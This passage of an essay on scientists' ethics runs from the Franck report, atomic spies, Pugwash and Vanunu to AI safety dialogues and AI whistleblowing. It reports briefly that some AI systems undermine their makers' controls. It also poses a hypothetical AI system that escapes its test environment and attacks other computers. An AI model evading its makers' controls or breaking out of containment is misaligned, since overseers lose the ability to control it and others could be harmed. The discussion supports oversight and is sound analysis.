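Members of the Franck group helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published the report in May 1946. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that army censors had cut political passages as well as technical ones from the published version. They had inked over one sentence so heavily that he needed the original to decipher it. In that sentence, the committee feared that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany".

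Groves also kept the petition secret. When Szilard tried to publish it after Hiroshima, an intelligence officer wrote that Groves presumably did not want readers to think there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until the late 1950s.

Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, even asking Winston Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British, but found none. The less famous signers had less protection. According to the Nuclear Museum, few of them kept working on weapons after the war, many because they could not get security clearance and others because they still objected. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which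 is plausible but not proven.

Szilard had therefore underestimated the risk when he told his colleagues that they faced only their superiors' displeasure. They risked far less than a German who protested against Hitler, but a junior chemist could be forced out of her field over a petition that did Szilard little harm. Joint statements, which AI company employees also signed in 2026, make each signer less conspicuous but give an employer a list of names. A senior scientist who organises one owes the junior signers an honest account of what might happen to them.

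### Objecting and continuing to work

Teller told Szilard that if he came to share Szilard's moral objections, he would stop working on the bomb and probably would not start protesting. He seems to have thought it inconsistent to protest against the bomb while helping to build it. Most of the petitioners were not being inconsistent, because they objected to using the bomb before Japan had refused clear terms, and their final text did not rule out using it afterwards. Someone can consistently help to make a weapon that she thinks her country may need while opposing a particular use of it. The three people who voted to keep the bomb secret and unused had less reason to continue preparing it for an attack.

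On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, objecting removes a scientist's blame for sharing a wrong purpose, but not her blame for contributing knowingly. Her objection even proves that she knew. By July 1945, the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work for the bomb, so its staff often had little left to contribute. Resigning then would not have undone what they had done since 1942. A signer whose work the bomb still depended on needed a better reason to continue than the others did.

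One such reason is that insiders can still influence the outcome. The petitioners gave up some of that influence by not suggesting in either draft that they might stop work. Two months later Samuel Allison, a senior physicist, said in a speech that he would leave atomic energy and study the colours of butterflies if wartime secrecy did not end. Within days Nichols flew to Chicago to ask the physicists to keep quiet for a while, whereas the petition had received no response. By then the war was over and the government feared losing its experts, so the same threat might have failed in July.

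Szilard came to doubt that he had done enough even to warn. In his story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Russian occupiers try him for his part in the bombing of Hiroshima, and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves. This criticism is a little harsh, since Franck and others had insisted on that route, but Szilard had foreseen what would happen. A researcher who sends a warning through a manager with a reason to suppress it could ask for proof that it has arrived, and decide beforehand how long she will keep working without an answer.

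## Atomic spies, Pugwash and loyalty to humanity

The Chicago scientists warned their own government that the United States would start an arms race if it tried to keep the bomb to itself. At Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall also worried about an American monopoly, and he gave secrets of the bomb to the Soviet Union. In the 1950s, other scientists began meeting Soviet colleagues, with both governments' knowledge, to look for ways to limit the weapons. Hall and the organisers of those meetings could all appeal to loyalty to humanity to justify very different actions.

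### What the spies passed on

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. Late in 1944, aged 19, he used a short holiday in New York to contact Soviet officials and hand over his first documents, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* mentions two more deliveries in 1945. His most useful material described implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction.

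Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He gave the Soviets key information on implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a book by the historian David Holloway. They also knew from Fuchs how few bombs the United States had after the war (nine in 1946 and 56 in 1948). He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The FBI identified Hall the same year from a decoded Soviet telegram, but could not use the telegram in court without revealing that Americans were reading such messages. Agents questioned Hall in 1951 and let him go.

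Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994), citing other people's estimates without naming them, put the saving from all the idealistic spies together at about two years. The best estimates Holloway found for his book were that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. They tested their first in August 1949, which implies a similar saving. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, considers the saving very hard to measure, because Soviet physicists repeated all the work themselves and most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium.

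Spying plausibly saved the Soviet bomb project one to three years, but nobody can say how much of that was due to Hall. Fuchs sent much of the same information, so Hall's documents may have added little. But Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make his country waste money, and he had more reason to believe them when they came from two spies who did not know about each other.

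### Hall's reasons

Hall explained himself publicly only in the 1990s. *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) quotes a 1997 statement in which he wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb "if there should be a postwar depression". He feared that a depression might bring fascists to power in Washington, and that they could use the bomb to dominate the world. The Soviet Union was an ally bearing the brunt of the war against Hitler, and he thought that if it had the bomb too, each country would keep the other in check.

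Wellerstein is wary of this account because it was easier to talk about the balance of power in 1997 than in 1944. Hall's Soviet contact reported at the time that Hall trusted only the Soviet Union with such a weapon, according to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*. That would be a reason to want a Soviet monopoly rather than a balance. Hall also said he had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. But he went on to describe how the bomb worked, and after the war he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb from Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum. Someone who plans one small breach cannot count on stopping there, because whoever receives the first secret can then use it to pressure them for more.

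Fuchs spied because he was a communist. He said in his confession that he had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, and called the result "a controlled schizophrenia".

Hall's argument could still be a good one even if it was not why he acted. Its most obvious weakness is that he feared the United States might one day fall under a dictator, yet he helped to arm a country that already had one. Stalin's government had killed enormous numbers of its own people and later used labour camp prisoners to build its bomb. Hall admitted in 1997 that he had been mistaken about "the nature of the Soviet state", though he still thought he had been right in essence. His age and the wartime alliance excuse part of the mistake, but Western newspapers had covered Stalin's show trials in the 1930s.

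### One person deciding for everyone

Hall also could not take the secret back if he turned out to be wrong. Many other people at Los Alamos knew enough to do the same, and only one of them had to decide it was a good idea. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, so the action happens more often than it should.

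Suppose that giving away the secret would do more harm than good, and that each scientist who knows it has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. With *n* scientists, the chance that at least one gives it away is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Scientists who know the secret | Chance that at least one gives it away |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Even if all fifty were sensible people who wanted the best for humanity, the secret would almost certainly get out. If any one of ten scientists could disclose it alone, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be 65 per cent. Requiring at least six of the ten to vote in favour would reduce that to about 1 in 6,800. These figures assume that the scientists make mistakes independently. A vote gives less protection when they share the same politics and read the same newspapers, because such people tend to be wrong together.

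Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should be slower to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They should talk to the others if they can, and otherwise ask why nobody else who knows as much has acted, or defer to whoever has the authority to decide. Hall could hardly have discussed spying with his colleagues. But Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat were also worried about a monopoly, as The Nation points out, and none of them gave the Soviets the design. Hall may not have known what they thought, but he knew that hundreds of older physicists had the same secrets and apparently kept them. This was weaker evidence against spying than it looks, since some of them had not thought about the question and others were afraid.

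Hall could have replied that Roosevelt and Churchill were also making a choice for the whole world, without asking it, when they built the bomb in secret. That is true, and it is a good argument against their decision to use the bomb without warning, but it is a weaker defense of Hall's spying. A government that keeps a secret can still share it later, perhaps in return for something, while a spy who has handed it over can't take it back.

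### Whether the balance kept the peace

Hall's defenders argue that the risk he took had good results. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) recounts the journalist David Lindorff's argument in *Spy for No Country* that Hall and Fuchs ended the American nuclear monopoly and so made mutual deterrence possible. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Hall suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have attacked China with nuclear weapons around 1950. He was willing to "accept the charge" if he had helped prevent that, according to *The Unknown Jew Who Risked the Electric Chair To Save the Globe*, an admiring blog post.

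This is a serious argument, because without the spies the Soviet Union probably would not yet have had the bomb when the Korean War began. In November 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the war, President Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb was under active consideration. If having the bomb early ever made a difference for the Soviet Union, it was probably then.

The Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs in 1950, however, and no dependable way to drop them on American cities. Truman had other reasons for restraint, including the alarm of his allies and the size of the Soviet army in Europe. Some historians think the 1949 test made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. If so, the spies may have helped cause the crisis they are credited with containing. The FAS report also notes that the West did not use its years of nuclear monopoly to attack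 or expand.

Spying meant to create a balance may also have helped speed up the arms race, which Hall cannot have wanted. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced the second of Truman's orders on the hydrogen bomb in early 1950.

None of this proves that the world would have been safer if Hall had kept quiet. But he needed good reason in 1944 to think he was making it safer, and he can hardly have had one, since the outcome is so difficult to judge even now.

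### Bohr's open world

Bohr, the Danish physicist whose prediction of an arms race had worried Rotblat at Los Alamos, tried to prevent one by appealing to the two leaders who controlled the bomb. He expected the Soviets to build their own within a few years, so he thought secrecy would give only a short lead and create lasting suspicion. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without explaining how to make one, and to offer him a share in controlling it. Under his plan, each country would have to let the others see what its laboratories were doing.

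Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders rejected his idea and agreed to have him investigated, and Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Meanwhile, the army's security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught none of the real spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein notes.

Churchill had little reason to suspect Bohr. When the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitsa invited Bohr to move to Moscow, Bohr showed the letter to British intelligence and cleared his reply with them. In November 1945 Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to question Bohr about the bomb. Bohr told the authorities in advance, and his answers stayed close to what the Americans had already published.

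He had no more success in changing policy. In June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for free travel and exchange of information between countries. The Korean War broke out about two weeks later. Holloway doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944 or 1945 would have led him to accept international control, because he would still have wanted a bomb of his own. But a refusal would have done the Allies little harm if they had kept the design secret, and they would have learned early what they were facing.

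Bohr and Hall both wanted the Soviet Union to know more about the atomic bomb. Bohr left the decision to people who could ask for inspections in return, but Hall gave away information that his government might have traded.

### How Pugwash worked

After the hydrogen bomb, scientists from several countries appealed publicly to humanity. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and Albert Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955. Russell and Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, presented it to the press in London that July. The eleven signatories, among them a prominent French communist, said they spoke as human beings and not as members of any nation or creed. They asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

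Pugwash (2025), the organisation that grew out of the manifesto, still quotes its best-known line: "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." The signatories did not ask anyone to break a law or reveal a secret, although for a scientist, following the line literally would mean forgetting her promises and her fellow citizens.

The first meeting was in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The organisers invited them as individuals, so nobody officially spoke for a government. They kept journalists out of the discussions, and participants did not report who had said what. This allowed a Soviet physicist to ask whether a proposal would work without seeming to make an offer, and an American to admit a flaw in his government's position without conceding anything.

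Participants could then tell officials at home what they had learned, and some had excellent access to them. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to trace the effects of these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). One effect was on negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Americans wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union to check whether tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions, but the Soviets suspected the inspectors would spy. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic earthquake sensors, known as black boxes, to reduce the need for visits. In December Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year.

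Kennedy wanted more than three inspections. Khrushchev had apparently gathered from informal conversations with Americans that three would be enough, and he felt cheated. Unofficial talks could therefore mislead a government as well as inform it. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but not underground, where the black boxes would have been useful. Pugwash had helped make an agreement on inspections look possible, but the treaty succeeded partly because it left inspections out.

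Evangelista's evidence on missile defence is more impressive. Soviet officials tended to think that shooting down missiles was purely defensive and therefore harmless. At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that if one side built missile defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and both would end up poorer and no safer. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, but the Americans kept making the argument at later meetings and in a smaller US–Soviet group until several well-connected Soviet scientists accepted it and argued for it at home.

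The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites. Scientists were only one cause of it. Moscow's own defences were expensive and not very good, and American plans for a shield gave Soviet leaders a reason to bargain. But Soviet officials did come to accept recognisably the same argument they had first dismissed.

Pugwash's supporters claim more for it than Evangelista does. The preface to *Joseph Rotblat* credits it with a "substantial contribution" to the treaties that helped prevent nuclear war, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Evangelista's narrower claims about particular ideas and people are easier to defend.

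Critics of Pugwash usually said that the Soviet delegates could not speak freely. The Communist Party decided who could go and what positions they should take. A Soviet delegate who criticised his own government in front of the Americans might never be allowed to travel again, while an American who criticised his in front of the Soviets ran little risk. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an analysis that treated the conferences largely as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda.

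The critics were right that the Soviet delegates lacked freedom, but this also made the delegates useful as messengers. When they stopped objecting to an idea, someone in Moscow had probably allowed them to. Evangelista adds that outside ideas had difficulty reaching the Soviet leaders, but that in such a centralised state the leaders could act quickly on those that did. The criticism is a stronger objection to the claim that scientists from both sides put humanity before their states. Some of the Soviet delegates may have done so, while others were carrying out instructions.

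### Dialogue between AI rivals

The closest thing to Pugwash in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work in Canada and the United States, began them in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves or deceive their makers. The signatories included the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to IDAIS, senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically.

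In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai. Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, attended. The signatories of the group's statement, who included a researcher from Anthropic, cited evidence that some AI systems already undermine their makers' controls. They asked for mandatory safety testing and for red lines that an international body could help to verify, then presented the statement to Chinese officials and technology executives.

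At the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, participants predicted that within a year people with minimal skills would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). In the full text of their declaration (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), they asked the United States and China in particular to treat this as a common threat. They recommended testing the most capable models before release, delaying them where necessary and sharing signs of attacks with other countries.

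The two governments have since moved a little in that direction. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But presidents Trump and Xi ended their summit in Washington later that month without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

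A notification system resembles what the scientists in London had asked for, but that does not show they caused it. Evangelista could compare what people said at Pugwash with what Soviet officials wrote afterwards, and nobody can yet do that for Beijing or Washington. Participants in the AI dialogues also publish most of what they agree on, whereas the argument about missile defence took eight years of repetition, much of it in private. The less visible talks may therefore turn out to matter more. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) interviewed a man who had attended an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years.

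Scientists from the two countries have also cooperated on research. Americans and Chinese sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which covers topics such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and for the risk that people lose control of them. Agreeing on research priorities is easier than agreeing on limits, because a country can adopt a research agenda without giving anything up.

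Pugwash has taken up AI, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. On 13 July 2026 it gathered 20 specialists in Rome, including some from industry. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the participants thought that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough if an AI system determines what that person sees or leaves them no time to think. They did not issue a joint position.

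Over the next three days Pugwash helped run a larger assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. More than 200 people attended, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Their Rome Declaration called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and opposed letting AI systems improve themselves automatically unless people can monitor and stop them. Two weeks later more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. Clarke calls their request vague, and neither appeal has led to a treaty.

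Pugwash's old difficulty has also returned. Some researchers at Chinese companies need the state's permission to attend a meeting abroad. Professors such as Yao may have more freedom, but foreigners cannot easily tell how much. American participants who work for AI companies are also constrained, because they have signed confidentiality agreements and their employers compete with the Chinese firms represented at the meeting.

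### AI secrets taken to China

No known AI case resembles Hall's. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. While still at Google he discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up, founded another, and told investors he could reproduce Google's technology. In an application to a Chinese government talent programme, he wrote of helping China reach an international level in computing power. Patriotism may have been part of his motive, or he may have written what he thought officials wanted to hear. Xiaolang Zhang, who had worked on Apple's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before he joined a Chinese competitor.

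Ding and Zhang stood to gain personally, and neither is known to have argued that the world would be safer if China had what they took. Someone who sincerely made that argument would deserve a different moral judgment, but like Hall, she would be choosing for everyone, giving the model to an authoritarian government, and unable to take it back. She would also have less excuse than Hall, because China's companies are only months behind the American ones and there may be no monopoly for her to break.

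### What a scientist owes to foreigners

People who think a scientist owes more to her compatriots than to people in other countries have good reasons. Her compatriots paid for much of her education and share the cost of defending her, so she owes them something. They also rely on her to keep her promises, including promises of secrecy, when they plan that defence. If they elected the government, a scientist who gives its most dangerous secret to a rival overrides a decision that was theirs to make.

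Robert Goodin argued in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) that special duties to compatriots derive from duties everyone has to everyone else. People carry out these general duties better, he wrote, if they divide them up, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor, and states are a way of dividing them. On this view, a scientist may put her own country's safety first, but she cannot use that to justify work that endangers everyone, because the division exists for everyone's protection.

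These arguments support giving compatriots priority when a recruit cannot help everybody, but they do not justify harming foreigners in ways that would be wrong if the victims were compatriots. Loyalty to humanity is a strict duty in that respect, and it applies to her whether or not she considers herself a citizen of the world.

Helping foreigners is more demanding. The Chicago scientists' argument that people with special knowledge of a danger must warn those exposed to it also applies to foreigners, so an AI researcher who can pass on such a warning legally and without much sacrifice ought to do so. Doing more, such as spending years on talks with Chinese colleagues, is usually admirable rather than required, though it may come close to a duty for the few people whom both governments will listen to. Such talks don't have to be disloyal. The former American officials in Chow's article support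 them because they would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

Secretly helping another state against one's own is sometimes right. During the Second World War, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher in Berlin, told the British what he knew about German atomic research, and hardly anyone blames him. The German government was already waging a war of conquest and murdering millions of people, and Rosbaud warned its enemies rather than helping them build a weapon. Hall, by contrast, helped Stalin build one because of what a future American government might do.

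A harder case would be an AI researcher who finds a flaw that makes both American and Chinese systems liable to escape human control. Telling Chinese developers about it could protect Americans too, and need not give China an advantage. But a description of the flaw might help attackers or reveal how American systems work, and colleagues who have kept quiet may know of a risk in sharing it that she has missed. She should therefore first ask her employer and her government to pass on the warning. An incident line between the two countries would be well suited to this. If they refuse without a good reason and the danger is grave, she has a better case for warning everyone at once than for confiding in one rival government.

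## Mordechai Vanunu and the disclosure of state secrets

Four decades after Theodore Hall gave the secrets of the atomic bomb to one rival government, Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, gave his country's secrets to a newspaper. Israeli voters therefore learned them at the same time as Israel's enemies. An engineer who finds that a classified AI project is hiding something dangerous may think of doing what Vanunu did, and will want to know whether she has a duty to speak and whether any law would protect her.

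### What Vanunu revealed

Vanunu started work in 1976 at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert, after signing a promise of secrecy. He worked in Machon 2, an underground plant that extracted plutonium and made parts for bombs. In the early 1980s he became critical of the government, and security officers questioned him several times. He smuggled in a camera in 1985, left the job that October and brought his photographs to London in September 1986.

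The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) counted more than 60 photographs and put Israel's arsenal at 100 to 200 weapons, ten times the previous estimate. The plant was producing 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Israel had hidden it from satellites and inspectors in the 1960s by putting it beneath a little-used building. Journalists questioned Vanunu for four weeks. Theodore Taylor, who had run the Pentagon's nuclear tests, and the British nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby found his evidence convincing.

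Much of what Vanunu disclosed confirmed what experts already suspected, as MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) acknowledged. He added the size of the arsenal, photographs and the testimony of a named witness.

Israeli agents had seized him five days before the article appeared. A woman from Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and put him on a ship. For weeks, Israel did not admit that it was holding him. The campaigner Xanthe Hall recounts in *40 years later* (2026) that he gave reporters the details himself by writing them on his hand and holding it against the window of a prison van.

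After a secret trial, the court sentenced Vanunu in March 1988 to 18 years in prison for treason, espionage and collecting information to harm state security. He spent 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the authorities have forbidden him to leave Israel, speak to foreigners without permission or go within 500 metres of an airport. They jailed him again for three months in 2010 for meeting foreigners. The restrictions were still in force in 2026.

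### Israel's case and Rotblat's defence

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Defenders of this ambiguity usually argue that suspicion is enough to deter Israel's enemies, while silence spares Arab governments public pressure to build bombs themselves. Successive elected governments kept to the policy. Vanunu overrode their decision, broke a promise he had made freely, and revealed details of production that no voter needed. He dealt with a newspaper, not an enemy state, but publication made the details available to enemy states too.

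The broken promise and the technical details are the strongest parts of this case. The damage is harder to establish. Israel has maintained its nuclear ambiguity in the forty years since the article, and no Arab state has built a bomb, although outsiders cannot know what problems the disclosure caused in private. The case for the restrictions is much weaker. Israel's Supreme Court upheld them in 2019 because it thought Vanunu would almost certainly publish what he still knew, which by then was more than thirty years old. Ray Kidder, an American nuclear scientist, had offered to challenge any official claim that Vanunu had technical information not already public.

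Joseph Rotblat went to Tel Aviv in 1996 to ask for Vanunu's release. He said that Vanunu was not a traitor and that the sentence did not fit the crime, according to JTA's *Nobel laureate calls on Israel to release Vanunu from prison*. Even someone who thinks Vanunu was wrong to speak could accept the second claim, because eleven years of isolation would be a terrible punishment.

Three years earlier, Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, had argued that people like Vanunu would be necessary to a world without nuclear weapons. For other arms, it is generally good enough if inspectors can detect 90 to 95 per cent of violations. But a state that hid even a few nuclear weapons could blackmail everyone else. Rotblat wanted to close the gap with societal verification, in which citizens report their own country's breaches of an arms agreement:

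1. The treaty obliges every member state to make such reporting a legal right and a civic duty.
2. An international authority receives the reports, ignores anonymous ones and checks who sent the rest.
3. A few genuine reports are enough to start an investigation.
4. Scientists' organisations also watch for signs of secret work, such as colleagues who suddenly stop publishing.

Leo Szilard once suggested a million-dollar reward for informants, paid by the accused government, but Rotblat feared that money would encourage false reports and thought enough people would come forward without it. In a 1958 poll in six countries, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, compared with 69 per cent of other people, though telling a pollster this is much easier than doing it.

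In *Statement on Behalf of Mordechai Vanunu*, Daniel Ellsberg connected Vanunu's act with Rotblat's idea, but the act does not quite fit the idea. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its bombs did not breach that treaty, and no international authority had a right to Vanunu's report. Rotblat also listed Vanunu's punishment alongside the execution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom an American court had convicted of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Listing the cases together blurs the difference between helping a rival and reporting to a body that every party has agreed to trust.

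An AI treaty might need societal verification even more than a nuclear one. Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily tell what software is running on them, whereas the engineers can. But an American engineer could report her government far more safely than a Chinese engineer could report his. Rotblat answered that a dictatorship would have to either accept monitoring offices on its territory or stay out of the treaty, which would show that it meant to cheat. The offices would help only if they could protect the people who visit them.

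### When whistleblowing is a duty

In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known account of whistleblowing, in a discussion of private companies. In his view an employee may go public if the company will do serious harm to the public and she has told her superior and exhausted the channels inside the company. She *must* go public only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will bring the necessary change, with a chance of success worth the risk to her.

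In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that this account does not fit some of the most famous cases. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, warned against launching in cold weather. After the shuttle broke up in 1986, he told the official inquiry about his warning. It was too late to save the seven people on board, but Davis thinks he had to testify anyway, because if he had kept quiet, his own work would have helped the company mislead the inquiry.

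Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity. He holds that people must reveal a serious wrong if they learned of it through work they do voluntarily for the organisation, and if that work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. The duty applies only if their beliefs about the wrong and their contribution to it are justified and true. They can tell either the public or a suitable representative of it.

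Suppose an engineer tests a classified AI system for defending military networks. During one test, it breaks out of its test environment and starts attacking other computers. Her managers leave this out of their report to the Pentagon, which is about to deploy the system.

| | Vanunu | The AI engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **De George** | | |
| Serious harm to the public | Disputed, since the bombs might prevent a war or make one far worse | Likely, if the failure happens again after deployment |
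| Internal channels exhausted | No, though the country's leaders had approved the programme | Not yet |
| Convincing evidence | More than 60 photographs | Test logs, which she may not take home |
| A chance of success worth the risk | Good for informing the public, very poor for disarming Israel | Good if the report reaches someone independent |
| **Davis** | | |
| Serious wrongdoing | Disputed | Yes, since the managers are deceiving people who will rely on the system |
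| Own work contributes unless she or he speaks | Plausibly, since the arsenal contained plutonium he had helped to make | Yes, since her tests lend support to a false report |

On De George's account, Vanunu had no duty to go public, and it is doubtful that he was even permitted to. The requirement to exhaust internal channels makes little sense when the people at the top ordered what one objects to, but he could at least have tried a sympathetic member of parliament. On Davis's account, Vanunu had a duty to speak if Israel was doing something seriously wrong, but not if the arsenal was a legitimate deterrent, however sincere he was. On either account, a recruit still has to judge the project itself.

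Both accounts support the engineer's duty to report the failure, at least to someone in authority. They differ about a colleague from another team who hears about it over lunch. Davis's theory gives the colleague no duty to reveal the deception, because her own work contributes nothing to it. But the Chicago scientists argued that people with special knowledge of a danger must warn others, and their argument applies to her too. The engineer owes more because she is complicit, but the colleague should still pass on what she heard.

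Under De George's last condition, a large enough risk cancels the duty, which oddly means that a state can cancel it by threatening longer sentences. The condition is probably right as a limit on what anyone can demand of her, since hardly anyone has a duty to spend 18 years in prison. But she may still choose to accept the risk, and a harsh sentence doesn't show that the secret deserved protection.

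### Who can judge a secret

De George's accounts of harm and evidence are harder to apply to state secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much damage a disclosure would do, because the facts they need are also secret. But if they leave the question to officials, the officials will be judging their own conduct.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar points out in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that legislators and judges are supposed to check what the government does in secret, but get most of their information from the government. A leaker can help them, but she may know only some of the facts or have her own political aims. Sagar would therefore accept a leak only if it exposes an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence and does not endanger the public disproportionately. The leaker must also reveal no more than necessary and give her name, so that others can examine her motives.

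Candice Delmas, in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), calls unauthorised disclosure "political vigilantism", because the discloser takes over a decision the state has assigned to someone else. But she would permit it in more cases than Sagar would. She thinks it can be justified when it tells the public something they ought to know and debate, even if officials have not abused their powers, as long as the discloser takes care to limit the harm.

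Vanunu gave his name and had excellent evidence. He probably fails Sagar's first test, since the government was carrying out a policy its leaders had chosen, but he has a good case under Delmas's. Although voters can reasonably let officials keep a weapon's details secret, they cannot approve or reject an arsenal without knowing roughly how big it is. Israelis who suspected that their country had nuclear weapons could have voted for parties that opposed them, but they could not have known that the arsenal was ten times larger than experts thought.

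Vanunu did less well at limiting what he revealed. He gave the newspaper exact flow rates from the plant, which helped Barnaby check his story. Journalists could have used such details privately and printed only the conclusions.

Sagar and Delmas would agree more readily about the AI engineer, because managers who hide a failure from the people relying on them are abusing their authority. She may still be missing something, such as a safeguard she is not cleared to know about, so she should first look for someone who has the clearance to check and no part in the deception.

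### What came of the "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers said that whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Confidentiality agreements also kept them from speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

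The signers asked AI companies to give up such agreements, create an anonymous way to report risks, tolerate open criticism, and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. California has since required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and members of Congress have proposed federal protections, though it is unclear how much the letter influenced either. Protection for employees who go public has made the least progress in American law.

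### The law in late 2026

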